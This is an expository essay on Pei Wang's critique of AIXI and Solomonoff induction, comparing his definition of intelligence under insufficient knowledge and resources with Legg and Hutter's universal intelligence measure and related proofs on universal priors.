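# Pei Wang's critique of AIXI, Solomonoff induction and models of intelligence with unlimited resources

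## The models Wang rejects and the definition he starts from

AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power. Its inventor, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, regards it as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and by that definition AIXI is not intelligent.

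Hutter and Wang agree that nobody could build AIXI, but they disagree about what the model is good for. Hutter offers it as a definition of the problem that AI research is trying to solve, and leaves the limits of real hardware for later. Wang thinks that a model without those limits describes a different problem.

### Solomonoff induction

AIXI rests on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Suppose someone has seen the bits 010101 and wants to know what comes next. Solomonoff's method starts from a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. It considers every program for that machine and keeps the ones whose output begins with the bits seen so far. Each surviving program gets a weight, which halves with every extra bit of the program's length. In symbols, the total weight behind a string x is

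M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p for which the output U(p) begins with x.

Here U is the universal Turing machine and |p| is the length of program p in bits. (In the formal version, no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than one.) The predicted probability that the next bit is 0 is M(x0) / M(x), where x0 means x followed by a 0.

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program a weight of 1/1,048,576, so the shorter one counts 1,024 times as much. Suppose only two programs fit the string 010101: a 10-bit program that prints 01 forever, and a 20-bit program that prints 010101 and then only ones. The probability that the next digit is 0 is then 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%. If the next digit is 1 instead, the short program is ruled out and the long one gets all the weight, so evidence can overturn the initial preference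 for simplicity. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, reports that these predictions converge rapidly on the true probabilities, provided that some computable probability distribution generates the data. The length of each program, however, depends on which universal machine one picks.

### From prediction to action

Unlike Solomonoff's predictor, which only observes, Hutter's agent takes actions that affect what it observes next. In each cycle the agent outputs an action a, and the environment returns an observation o and a numerical reward r. The candidate programs are now possible environments, which take the agent's actions as input and output observations and rewards. As before, the agent discards the programs that conflict with its history and weights the rest by length. *The AIXI Architecture*, by Selmer Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu in the Stanford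 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares this part of the agent to an ideal scientist who starts with every possible hypothesis and rules some out as data arrive.

Planning comes on top. Write h for the history so far and P for the probabilities that the weighted programs supply. The value of a history is the best total reward that the agent can expect from there on:

V(h) = max over a of Σ P(o, r | h, a) × [ r + V(h, a, o, r) ]

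The sum runs over every observation and reward that could follow action a. The term V(h, a, o, r) is the value of the resulting longer history, so the formula is recursive and repeats for each cycle until the end of the agent's lifetime. AIXI takes the action that maximizes the sum.

A small example shows how the two parts work together. Suppose two environments remain possible, with program lengths of 10 and 11 bits, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and only one cycle is left. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. Pressing the right button gives 0 in the first and 3 in the second. The expected reward is 2/3 for left and 1 for right, so AIXI presses right, even though the environment that rewards this choice is less probable.

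AIXI assumes unlimited computation in two places, its set of programs and its planning. The set of programs is infinite and includes programs that run forever without producing the next output. No general method can identify these in advance, so no computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly. In planning, looking 20 cycles ahead with ten possible actions and ten possible responses per cycle means evaluating 10^40 histories. Hutter calls incomputability the model's major drawback and constructs a bounded variant, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to length l and running time t. Its computing time is still of the order of t × 2^l.

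Hutter's reason for assuming unlimited computing power is also the best reason for taking AIXI seriously. Such power would make optimal chess trivial, since a machine could search the whole game, but it would not do the same for driving a car, because nobody has stated exactly what problem a driver solves. Some part of intelligence would therefore still need explaining, and AIXI is a proposal about what that part is.

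### The universal intelligence measure

In 2007 Hutter and his doctoral student Shane Legg turned the model into a scale. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and other experts, extracted what they took to be the common core, and formalised it. Put informally, an agent is more intelligent the better it reaches its goals across many different environments. The formal version is

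Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds one, and V(π, μ) is the total reward π can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that produces it, so 2^(−K(μ)) is the same kind of weight as in Solomonoff's formula. The same expected reward adds 1,024 times as much to the score in an environment with a complexity of 10 bits as in one with a complexity of 20 bits.

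Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that puts AIXI first, so AIXI's maximal score is not an independent finding. The formula ignores the resources an agent uses to make its decisions, which is the important feature for Wang's purposes. Two agents that make the same moves get the same score, even if one needs a second for each move and the other a billion years. Legg and Hutter left resources out deliberately because they think resource limits do not belong in a definition of intelligence.

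### Insufficient knowledge and resources

Wang has worked since the early 1990s on one AI system, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which draws conclusions from whatever evidence it has and revises them as more arrives. He built it around a definition of intelligence that he has kept almost unchanged since his 1995 doctoral thesis.

Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence, in short, as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". He calls the second half the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources (AIKR) and breaks it into three requirements.

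The system must be *finite*, meaning that its speed and memory stay roughly constant over any period. Every machine is finite, but Wang also wants the system to manage its limited capacity itself, whereas on an ordinary computer with a full disk, the user decides which files to delete.

The system must work in *real time*. New tasks can arrive at any moment, including while the system is busy, and each comes with some time pressure. A correct answer loses value the later it comes, and may become worthless.

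The system must be *open*, meaning that it may restrict the form of its input, such as the language, but not the content. It has to cope with evidence that contradicts its existing beliefs and with tasks that nobody prepared it for.

Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to deal with the future within these limits. He judges it by the attempt, not the outcome, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its experience has adapted even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse.

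The word "insufficient" is important because it is stronger than "limited". A sorting program runs on limited memory and a limited processor, but these resources are sufficient because it has a correct procedure and enough time to finish for any list within its range. Wang uses the same distinction to separate his view from its closest predecessor, the "bounded rationality" of the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. A system can satisfy a bound by accepting only the tasks it can already handle, but Wang's openness requirement rules this out.

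His online chapter *Intelligence under restriction* illustrates the point with time. If an algorithm takes 3 seconds to solve a problem, a user who can wait only 2 seconds usually gets nothing, and a user who waits 4 seconds more than necessary gets nothing extra. The algorithm determines the running time, regardless of the user's needs. "Anytime" algorithms partly remedy this by improving an answer step by step and stopping whenever the user likes. Wang acknowledges them but thinks they address one aspect of the shortage of resources while the rest of the design still assumes resources are plentiful.

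Wang's alternative is NARS, a program he describes in *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*. It gives every task a priority between 0 and 1 and divides its time in proportion, so a task with priority 0.8 gets twice as much time as one with priority 0.4. Priorities decay over time. When NARS finds an answer to a question, it reports it at once, then keeps looking at a lower priority and reports again if it finds a better one. A user with only 2 seconds may therefore still get an answer, and waiting longer may produce a better one. But if the task pool fills up, NARS can drop a question before finding any answer.

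Crosby and Shevlin (2020) doubt that intelligence requires insufficient knowledge and resources. Their example is the honeybee, which navigates with a complex and resilient set of methods and rarely, if ever, lacks the resources to do so. Wang has a reply to this example, which is that AIKR describes a system's overall situation and allows for individual tasks that the system can handle comfortably. Crosby and Shevlin quote that reply, then imagine an agent with bountiful knowledge and resources in every domain, which they would still call intelligent. Under Wang's definition, it would not be. I don't think this refutes the definition, since a definition may depart from some intuitions, but it is a problem for Wang because he wants his definition to stay close to common usage.

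AIXI clearly fails the first two requirements. It has no fixed capacity to manage, and its environment does not change between a percept and the next action, however long the computation takes. Whether its knowledge is insufficient depends on what counts as sufficient. AIXI does not know at first which environment it is in, and it learns from experience, so it does adapt in the ordinary sense. But Wang counts knowledge as sufficient when a system knows a procedure that solves its problem perfectly. If the problem is to maximise expected reward under Solomonoff's weights, AIXI has such a procedure from the start, because its sum already includes every environment that the theory allows.

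Wang also objects that in Hutter's framework the agent's actions change only its rewards and never the environment. This is too strong as stated, because in Hutter's definition each new percept can depend on the entire history of actions. For example, an agent that burns a bridge will later find it gone. The agent cannot, however, change the underlying program that determines how the world responds.

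The two sides also measure different things. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is an ability that never changes, however impressive it is. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) writes S(t) for a system's problem-solving skill at time t and ties intelligence to the rate at which S(t) changes with experience. A program that plays superb chess on its first day and equally well a year later has a high S(t) but a rate of change of zero. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up rewards, so learning raises the score only through the rewards it brings.

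### Why Wang thinks small repairs will not do

Wang's general thesis implies that engineers cannot treat AIXI as a first approximation and add limits later. In *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality* (2011), published in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, he argues that traditional models of rationality typically assume some form of sufficient knowledge and resources. Minor revisions or extensions of them will not yield a model that works under AIKR, so a new model has to assume from the start that knowledge and resources are insufficient.

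Four years later, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, Wang and Hammer spelled out the four assumptions they meant. They criticize decision theory and reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, and name AIXI as an influential model in that tradition. AIXI and NARS treat the four assumptions as follows.

| Traditional assumption | In AIXI | In NARS |
|---|---|---|
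| The system selects from a complete list of actions | A fixed set of possible outputs | The system takes up candidate goals one by one and constructs some of them along the way |
| Beliefs form a probability distribution | Solomonoff's weights over all programs | Each statement has its own evidence, and beliefs may conflict |
| One function assigns a value to every state | Total reward | The system judges an action against the goals active at the moment |
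| The system can afford the computation | Unlimited computing power | The time for each task depends on its priority and on competing tasks |

The second row shows the sharpest break with Solomonoff. NARS attaches two numbers to each belief. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable, and confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the total amount of evidence. Three favourable cases out of four give a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8, while 300 out of 400 give the same frequency but a confidence of about 0.998. These numbers need not form a consistent probability distribution across all the system's beliefs, because a system short of time usually cannot maintain one. Wang and Hammer also reinterpret Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Solomonoff treats simple hypotheses as more likely to be true, whereas NARS prefers them because they take fewer resources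 to use. Simplicity therefore affects how NARS allocates its time but not how strongly it believes something.

On this argument, small repairs fail because the four assumptions depend on one another. Without unlimited resources, a system can no longer list every action, keep all its beliefs consistent, or weigh each action against all its goals. A designer who relaxes one assumption and keeps the other three is therefore relying on computation that the system does not have. Wang and Hammer conclude that the traditional models should not serve as ideals to approximate, because their assumptions change the nature of the problem.

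This is a good argument against adding a time limit to AIXI and leaving everything else alone, but a weaker argument that no series of revisions could succeed. A working NARS shows that a model without the four assumptions is possible, but not that nobody could reach such a model by revising one that has them. Wang and Hammer say they have no space to discuss approaches that give up only some of the four. They also concede that NARS makes the same choice as the traditional model when all the actions are listed and only one can be taken, so the two kinds of model can agree, at least where the old assumptions hold.

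Wang's case against AIXI as an ideal also depends on the claim that a system with limited resources does not necessarily converge on one with unlimited resources as its supply grows. He asserts this without proof in *Intelligence under restriction*.

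## The dispute over what intelligence means

Wang made his claim about convergence in reply to a short passage by Legg and Hutter. They listed four definitions that mention efficiency or limited resources, including Wang's, in their survey of earlier definitions of machine intelligence. They wrote that adding resource limits to a definition is "either superfluous, or wrong".

### Legg and Hutter's objection

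Legg and Hutter think limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality. If so, every intelligent system has them, and a definition need not mention them. They suggest that the other three definitions in the group may have no fault beyond this harmless redundancy. If the limits are not fundamental, they argue, someone might discover a new model of computation vastly more powerful than today's, and it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They also imagine a rat with human-level abilities to learn and solve problems, and argue that nobody would think it more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller.

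Wang quotes both examples but not the next paragraph, where Legg and Hutter call efficiency a key goal of AI research. They want algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. Both sides want efficient systems but disagree about whether efficiency is part of what "intelligence" means.

The objection that the requirement is superfluous applies better to the word "limited" than to Wang's stronger word, "insufficient", which excludes some machines, such as one running an ordinary sorting program. Wang admits that even requiring finite resources looks trivial, but he includes the requirement mainly to constrain theoretical models, most of which ignore resource limits. AIXI is one of these models, and it ranks highest on Legg and Hutter's scale, so leaving the limits out of the definition makes a difference.

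The fast computer is a better example, but Wang's definition does not automatically exclude it. Whether resources are insufficient depends on the tasks, and an open system may receive any task. If a planner considers ten actions and ten possible responses per cycle, each further cycle multiplies the number of histories by 100, so a computer a trillion times faster could look only six cycles further ahead. A huge but finite machine would still face tasks that need more resources than it has, and Wang could call it intelligent if it coped with them by adapting.

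For a machine with no limits at all, however, Wang accepts the conclusion that Legg and Hutter find odd. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, the online book that contains *Intelligence under restriction*, he argues that a problem needs intelligence only until someone has a procedure that solves it with the available resources, after which computation is enough. He uses this to explain the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling a program intelligent once it works.

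Suppose NARS moved to faster and faster hardware until every task it happened to receive was easy. It would be strange if its intelligence disappeared while its program stayed the same. Wang's definition can avoid this result because it describes intelligence as a *capacity* to adapt while knowledge and resources are insufficient, and a system can keep a capacity that it is not using. On this reading, the upgraded NARS still qualifies as intelligent, and so might some of the well-resourced agents that Crosby and Shevlin imagined. AIXI does not, because it cannot choose an action before it finishes an infinite calculation. This reading makes Wang's definition easier to defend, but he does not spell it out, and he sometimes treats insufficient knowledge and resources as conditions in which the system actually works.

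The rat is a good counterexample to any definition that ranks systems by how few resources they use, but Wang's definition isn't one of them. The rat and the human both face tasks that exceed their resources, and if they learn equally well, his definition doesn't rank the rat higher. His later work is more open to this objection. In 2022, Wang proposed that when versions of NARS are compared, the more intelligent control mechanism is the one that uses time and memory more efficiently, other things being equal. A version that matched another's performance with half the memory would then rank higher, which is the kind of judgement the rat example is meant to discredit. However, he limits this rule to versions of one design. When he compares NARS with people or animals, what matters most is how performance changes with experience.

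Legg and Hutter raise a similar objection to a test by W. D. Smith, who allowed only problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some power of the problem's size. They suggest that if a breakthrough let agents solve harder problems, those agents would be more intelligent. This is a fair objection to Smith's test, but it does not apply to Wang, because he restricts the system's resources rather than the tasks.

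### Does it matter how a machine succeeds?

The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter reply that they care whether an agent succeeds in a wide variety of environments, not whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. The method matters to Wang, because a stored table seems a clear case of a fixed ability.

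Wang cannot easily dismiss a lookup table that has a separate entry for every possible history. Such a table can contain the replies a learner would give after each history, so its performance will improve with experience exactly as the learner's does. Measuring how fast skill grows, as Wang proposes, cannot distinguish the two, so he has to appeal to what happens inside the machine or to the resources it needs.

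The second appeal is stronger. Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, points out that even an hour's walk through a city involves far too many interacting variables for anyone to compute the responses in advance and store them. A finite machine that succeeds across many environments must therefore work out its responses as it goes. This helps Wang explain why resource limits matter, but it also gives some support to the charge of superfluity. Among machines that people can build, those that score well on Legg and Hutter's scale will probably have to adapt in something like Wang's sense, so the two definitions differ most sharply over machines that nobody can build.

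### When a theory may ignore limits

Wang accepts in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that every theory, including his own, leaves out details. He objects to Hutter's theory because it leaves out a defining feature of intelligence. He also rejects the usual defence that scientists tackle one difficulty at a time, because he regards shortages of time, memory and knowledge as aspects of a single problem.

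Hutter defines the unbounded problem first and approximates the solution afterwards. Legg and Hutter defend the same order for their measure of intelligence by comparing it with the mathematical definition of randomness. An infinite sequence is random, roughly, if it has no significant regularity. Nobody can check for every regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of tests. Defining randomness as passing those tests would be a mistake, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes. For example, if the only test were for equal numbers of zeros and ones, 010101… would count as random. Legg and Hutter conclude that one should define the concept as cleanly as possible and then look for better tests.

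This is a good defence of an uncomputable *measure*, since a definition of intelligence need not be easy to apply and their formula can in principle score an ordinary, finite agent. It is a weaker defence of AIXI as a *model*, because Hutter removes the limits of the agent that the theory describes. In the randomness case, the limits belong to the statistician, and the sequence has no task to finish.

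Whether a factor can be ignored depends on the question. A physicist can ignore friction when calculating a planet's orbit, because including it would hardly change the answer, but not when explaining how brakes work. Computing time may likewise be ignorable when the question is which action the evidence favours, so Hutter can ask what the best choice would be and treat the computation needed to find it separately. But when the question is how a system should decide what to think about next, the shortage of time creates the problem, so a model without that shortage cannot address it.

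AIXI can also serve as an upper limit on Legg and Hutter's scale, even if real systems do not approach it as they get more resources. But an engineer cannot tell from an upper limit which changes will improve a real system. For AIXI to guide those changes, Hutter needs some connection between resembling AIXI more closely and performing better with limited resources. Wang denies that there must be such a connection, and mathematical proofs can settle at least part of that disagreement.

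Legg and Hutter's measure also penalizes slow learning but not slow thinking. They point out that an agent that learns slowly from data misses rewards in the meantime. An agent that thinks slowly loses nothing, because the environment waits for each action. One could therefore add time pressure to the measure by using environments that don't wait, without mentioning resources in the definition of intelligence. This would meet part of Wang's real-time requirement and keep Legg and Hutter's principle that only performance counts.

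To turn their definition of intelligence into a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also depends on a program's running time. They reason that a short program that runs for an enormous time is not particularly simple. Running time would then help determine how simple an environment is, but the time an agent takes to think would still not lower its score.

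Reinforcement learning offers some practical evidence for starting from idealised theory. Wang has argued that the optimality built into many learning algorithms conflicts with AIKR. Crosby and Shevlin answer that many algorithms in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks through rewards, are based on convergence proofs, but that researchers often apply them where the proofs' assumptions fail. An idealised theory can evidently be useful where its assumptions do not hold, though this does not show that AIXI in particular is a useful starting point.

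### Wang's four tests of a definition

Part of this dispute is about how to use the word "intelligence." Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which reports how people use a term, from a working definition, which sets a goal for research. He judges working definitions by four tests that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap applied to the concept of probability. A good definition should be similar to common usage, exact, fruitful for research, and simple.

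The similarity criterion requires a definition to fit the clear cases. Wang holds that it must include normal human beings, allow for animals and machines, and exclude ordinary programs for sorting or arithmetic. Legg and Hutter's measure gives the right result in several cases. IBM's Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A very simple learner, which records the rewards that follow each action and usually repeats the most rewarding action, scores higher. Wang would also rate Deep Blue low, but because its ability is fixed.

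Legg and Hutter do not know how well a person would score on their measure, and suggest that some learning algorithms might compare well with people, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. This makes it harder for their definition to pass Wang's test, because he treats the human mind as the most typical example of intelligence. He also argues that people do not regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem, and that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit. The first argument has some force, but the second is weaker because examiners may limit time for convenience.

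A forum comment, *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, points out that a billion dollars would greatly increase a person's ability to achieve goals without making the person more intelligent. This is a stronger objection to Legg and Hutter's informal definition than to their formula, because the formula places every agent in the same set of environments, and money would be part of an environment.

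Legg and Hutter's definition is more exact than Wang's. Their formula gives each agent a definite score once someone has chosen a universal Turing machine. They acknowledge that a different machine can change how agents compare, and that nobody has found an elegant way to choose one. They expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine is simple. Wang's definition gives no score. He regards intelligence as a matter of degree and says one system can exceed another by acquiring knowledge in more forms, reorganising it in more complicated ways, or adapting more efficiently. He does not say how to compare two systems when each is better in a different respect.

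Wang calls a definition fruitful if it guides design. His own does so quite directly. If a system cannot count on having a complete procedure for each problem, it needs small, general steps that it can combine while running, and NARS consists of such inference rules and a mechanism for choosing among them. Legg and Hutter's definition specifies what to maximise but not how to divide limited time between tasks. However, it is closely connected to a body of theorems about optimal agents. Which definition is more fruitful depends on whether one wants a design or a theory, at least until one approach produces clearly better systems.

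Both definitions are short enough to pass the test of simplicity, but Thórisson questions the test. He argues that longer working definitions are often preferable in the early stages of a field, because people trying to be brief can leave out something essential.

Wang admires the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence but finds it weaker on similarity and fruitfulness. He does not call it wrong, and concludes that AIXI and NARS address different problems. He also says that researchers weight these four tests subjectively, so the tests cannot show that Legg and Hutter should give up their definition. His claim that AIXI is a poor guide for building real systems, by contrast, could be false under any definition of "intelligence".

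### The survey and the 2020 symposium

In a survey by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, 58.6% of 567 respondents agreed with Wang's definition. Hammer and Lofthouse, who both work on NARS, report in *State of AI at the dawn of 2021* (2021) that it was the most agreed-upon definition in the survey. They also report that some respondents objected to the resource constraint and to the need to adapt in real time, which are the parts of the definition that exclude AIXI.

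The result is evidence that Wang's definition is reasonably close to how the respondents use the word, which is relevant to his test of similarity. It provides little evidence about the other three tests. It also does not show that 58.6% reject Legg and Hutter's view, since someone can agree that intelligence involves adapting under pressure and still think that an unlimited agent would be intelligent.

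People's reasons are clearer in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*'s special issue “On Defining Artificial Intelligence” (Monett, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), which published commentaries on Wang's paper together with his response.

Thórisson, one of the editors, strongly supports Wang and calls his definition the most important one proposed so far, because it focuses on how a system handles novelty. He also generalizes Wang's argument about defining features. If researchers leave a key aspect of a phenomenon out of their working definition, they may end up studying something else without noticing. For example, a psychologist who defined cognitive development as the difference in a person's abilities between two dates would collect measurements and miss the process that connects them. The argument is sound, but it supports Wang's definition only if scarcity is a key aspect of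 intelligence, which Legg and Hutter deny.

Thórisson also thinks "adaptation" is too broad, since species adapt through evolution and even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. Wang's paper already excludes evolution by requiring adaptation within one system's lifetime. Thórisson wants the definition itself to make the distinction, so he adds that the adaptation must be "discretionarily constrained". By this he means that an intelligent agent can accept or invent arbitrary constraints, such as doing the dishes before noon without breaking any.

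Crosby and Shevlin take a position between the two sides. They describe AIXI as an extreme version of the search for a general principle of intelligence, concerned almost exclusively with solving tasks. They credit Wang with avoiding this extreme but think he goes too far in the other direction. Besides the well-resourced expert, they describe a "Fragile Genius", such as a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but cannot reliably feed or clothe himself. He copes badly with shortage and uncertainty, yet most people would call him intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin think Wang's definition does well on his own four tests, but they want it to give more weight to success at complex tasks.

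Other contributors questioned Wang's definition. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, preferred a wider one. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang sets out to define a research field but defines only intelligence, and that his definition is really a theory of intelligence. If Rapaport is right, usefulness is not enough to justify Wang's choice. A theory of intelligence can be false, so Wang would need evidence that the things people call intelligent depend on insufficient knowledge and resources.

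### A more recent comparison

Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares several definitions and favors a position closer to Wang's. His main objection to Legg and Hutter is that they treat intelligence as a property of software alone, when a program's success also depends on the hardware that runs it and on the environment that determines what counts as success. He adds that a suitable choice of universal Turing machine can make any software agent optimal by Legg and Hutter's measure. If so, the measure's dependence on that choice, which they hoped would be minor, is a serious problem for their claim to an objective scale.

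Bennett thinks Wang's definition avoids this difficulty and already implies an ability to satisfy goals in a wide range of environments. That ability does not follow directly from the definition, because Wang judges adaptation by the attempt, which may fail. Bennett also paraphrases the definition as adaptation with *limited* resources, which loses Wang's distinction between limited and insufficient resources.

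Bennett proposes that one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. He includes efficiency in this, measured by how much data and energy a system uses. That makes Legg and Hutter's rat a more direct challenge to Bennett than to Wang. If the rat could learn everything a human can while using less energy, Bennett would have reason to rank it above the human.

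## What proofs and working programs show about approaching the ideal

Wang's case against AIXI as a guide for building real systems rests on his claim that a system with limited resources need not converge on an unlimited one as its resources grow. Proofs and working approximations of AIXI can each test part of this claim. The results undermine several claims made for AIXI, though often for reasons unrelated to limits on time or memory.

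### Counting evidence instead of weighing programs

Solomonoff's method needs a complete set of hypotheses and a prior, which gives each hypothesis a starting weight, before it receives any observations. NARS has neither, and instead records how far experience has supported each statement and forms new statements as it runs.

Wang (2001), in *Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty*, uses the statement "crows are black" as an example. After three black crows out of four, the statement has a frequency f of 3/4 and a confidence c of 4/5. Confidence is w/(w + 1), where w is the amount of evidence, here four crows. The 1 is the usual value of a constant k, the amount of new evidence that counts as the near future. One more crow will move the frequency to either 3/5 or 4/5, a range whose width, 1/5, equals 1 − c. If a second, separate sample contains nine black crows out of ten, NARS pools the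 two samples and gets 12 out of 14, a frequency of 6/7 with a confidence of 14/15.

Wang comments only briefly on Solomonoff directly. Temple University's *NARS as an AGI*, a set of notes for Wang's course, describes Solomonoff's predictions as optimal if the environment follows some computable probability distribution. The notes argue that under AIKR, a conclusion is valid if the available evidence supports it, and nobody can justify it by showing that it will, or probably will, turn out correct. Frequency and confidence therefore require no assumption about future evidence. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence* points out that a high confidence does not mean that the frequency is close to the true probability.

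NARS thus avoids Solomonoff's assumption by giving up his guarantee. In the earlier example of the string 010101, Solomonoff's method predicted a 0 with a probability of 99.9%. NARS could form the statement "a 0 follows a 1", which both cases in the string support, but its confidence would be only 2/3. Nothing guarantees that NARS would form the statement at all.

When NARS has to choose between statements, it combines the two numbers into an expectation:

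e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2 = (w+ + k/2) / (w + k).

Here w is all the evidence and w+ the favourable part of it, so the expectation for the four crows is 0.7. A Bayesian who began with k imaginary observations, half of them favourable, would get the same number, so k serves partly as a prior. Wang calls k a "personality parameter" and says that it has no optimum value. His claim to need no prior therefore holds for the record of evidence, but not entirely for the decisions that NARS bases on that record.

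Wang (2011) also objects in *Formalization of Evidence* that a single number for a degree of belief lacks the information needed to revise it. This is true of a probability on its own, since 0.75 could come from observing four crows or 400. But it is not a good objection to Solomonoff induction, because that method keeps the whole sequence and reweights every program after each bit. Wang's better objection is that no finite system has the resources to do this.

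### How one environment can get half the weight

Legg and Hutter knew that their measure of intelligence depends on the choice of universal Turing machine. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, proved how large the effect can be.

For any environment and any whole number n, there is a universal machine that gives that environment a weight of 1/2 and all other environments together a weight of less than 2^(−n). On this machine, the one-bit program "1" produces the chosen environment. A program that starts with between one and n zeros, followed by a 1, never halts. If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would, so it is still universal. The chosen environment gets its large weight because its program is only one bit long, while the extra zeros reduce the weight of all the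 others.

With n = 10, the other environments have a combined weight of less than 1/1,024. An agent that earns 0.9 in the chosen environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.45, while an agent that earns nothing in the chosen environment but excels everywhere else scores under 0.001. Hibbard adds that someone could choose an environment that gives AIXI no reward for its first n moves but gives another agent full reward. On a machine that favours this environment, the other agent could outscore an AIXI built on a different machine.

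This is a serious problem for the measure, but it arises however much computing power the agents have, so it is separate from the problem Wang raises. Hibbard does find Wang's argument for including finite resources convincing, and he builds a finite version of the measure. He models each environment as a machine with a limited number of states and gives equal weight to all environments with the same number of states. This also lets him give complex environments more weight than simple ones. He sees a case for doing so because the programs serve as the questions in an intelligence test, and longer programs are harder questions.

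The finite measure fails to distinguish between agents if no environment ever returns to a state it has already been in. Every agent then gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. If those are 0 and 1, a fast learner and an agent that acts at random both score 0.5. This happens because for every environment that gives a reward of 1 on reaching a new state, there is another that gives 0 and is otherwise identical, and the agent cannot tell from what it has seen which one it is in. Hibbard thinks our universe meets this condition, since some irreversible process is always under way somewhere. He therefore proposes writing the environments as programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language, which makes it easier to predict the future from the past.

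Hibbard limits the environments but not the agent. His measure, like Legg and Hutter's, ignores how long an agent thinks, so it leaves out Wang's real-time requirement. The tie applies to NARS as much as to AIXI. Wang could call NARS intelligent even in a world where learning never helps, because he judges adaptation by whether a system tries to adapt. But learning only helps if the world has some regularity, and a shortage of resources does not create that regularity.

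### AIXI with a bad prior

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) expected AIXI to be essentially independent of the choice of universal machine, but had no proof. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved the opposite in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, and described their results as entirely negative.

For a Solomonoff predictor facing a computable sequence, changing the universal machine that defines its prior changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The data keep arriving whatever it predicts, so they eventually correct a bad prior. AIXI's actions affect which data it receives, so it may never receive the data that would correct a bad prior.

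Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any computable policy (a rule for acting), however poor, there is a universal machine that gives a high weight to a punishing world. This world behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again after the first deviation. Suppose the punishing world has a weight of 10/11 and the normal possibilities together have 1/11. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the expected value of deviating is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the expected value of following the policy is above 0.1, AIXI will follow it. While AIXI does so, the punishing world and the normal possibilities lead to the same observations, so the weights never change.

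For instance, the policy might predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and AIXI would then do worse than random guessing. For any machine used to score agents, an AIXI built on some other machine gets almost the lowest possible score.

Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing, because for any policy one can construct environments that reward it and punish its rivals. They conclude that every known optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on the choice of machine. They call AIXI a "relative theory" but think it may still serve as a gold standard.

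Despite these proofs, AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes. The proofs also rely on contrived machines. A "natural" machine might avoid the problems they show, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural".

AIXI fails in these examples despite having unlimited computing power, so they do not support Wang's argument about time and memory. They better fit the other half of AIKR, insufficient knowledge. Leike and Hutter explain that an agent like AIXI "does not have enough time to explore sufficiently", because it has to start collecting rewards early. Unlimited computation does not give it unlimited experience. The examples also weaken Wang's description of AIXI as having sufficient knowledge. AIXI perfectly maximizes expected reward under its prior, but if the prior is bad, it may earn very little in its actual environment. Adding exploration helps,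 but the agent then has to take actions that it rates as very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Does more computing bring a system closer?

A finite system can score as close to AIXI as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table. Suppose the first reward counts for half of the total, the second for a quarter, and so on. A system could look up AIXI's move for every possible history in the first ten cycles, then repeat one arbitrary move. Its score would be within 1/1,024 of AIXI's.

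This shows that a finite system can approach AIXI's score. But the proof shows only that such a table exists, and filling it in would require already knowing AIXI's choices. The table also has a fixed ability, which Wang would not count as intelligence.

Wang claims only that more resources do not *necessarily* bring a system closer to the ideal. For example, suppose three programs fit the data so far.

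| Program length | Weight | Next bit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 1 | 1 second |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 2 seconds |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 1 hour |

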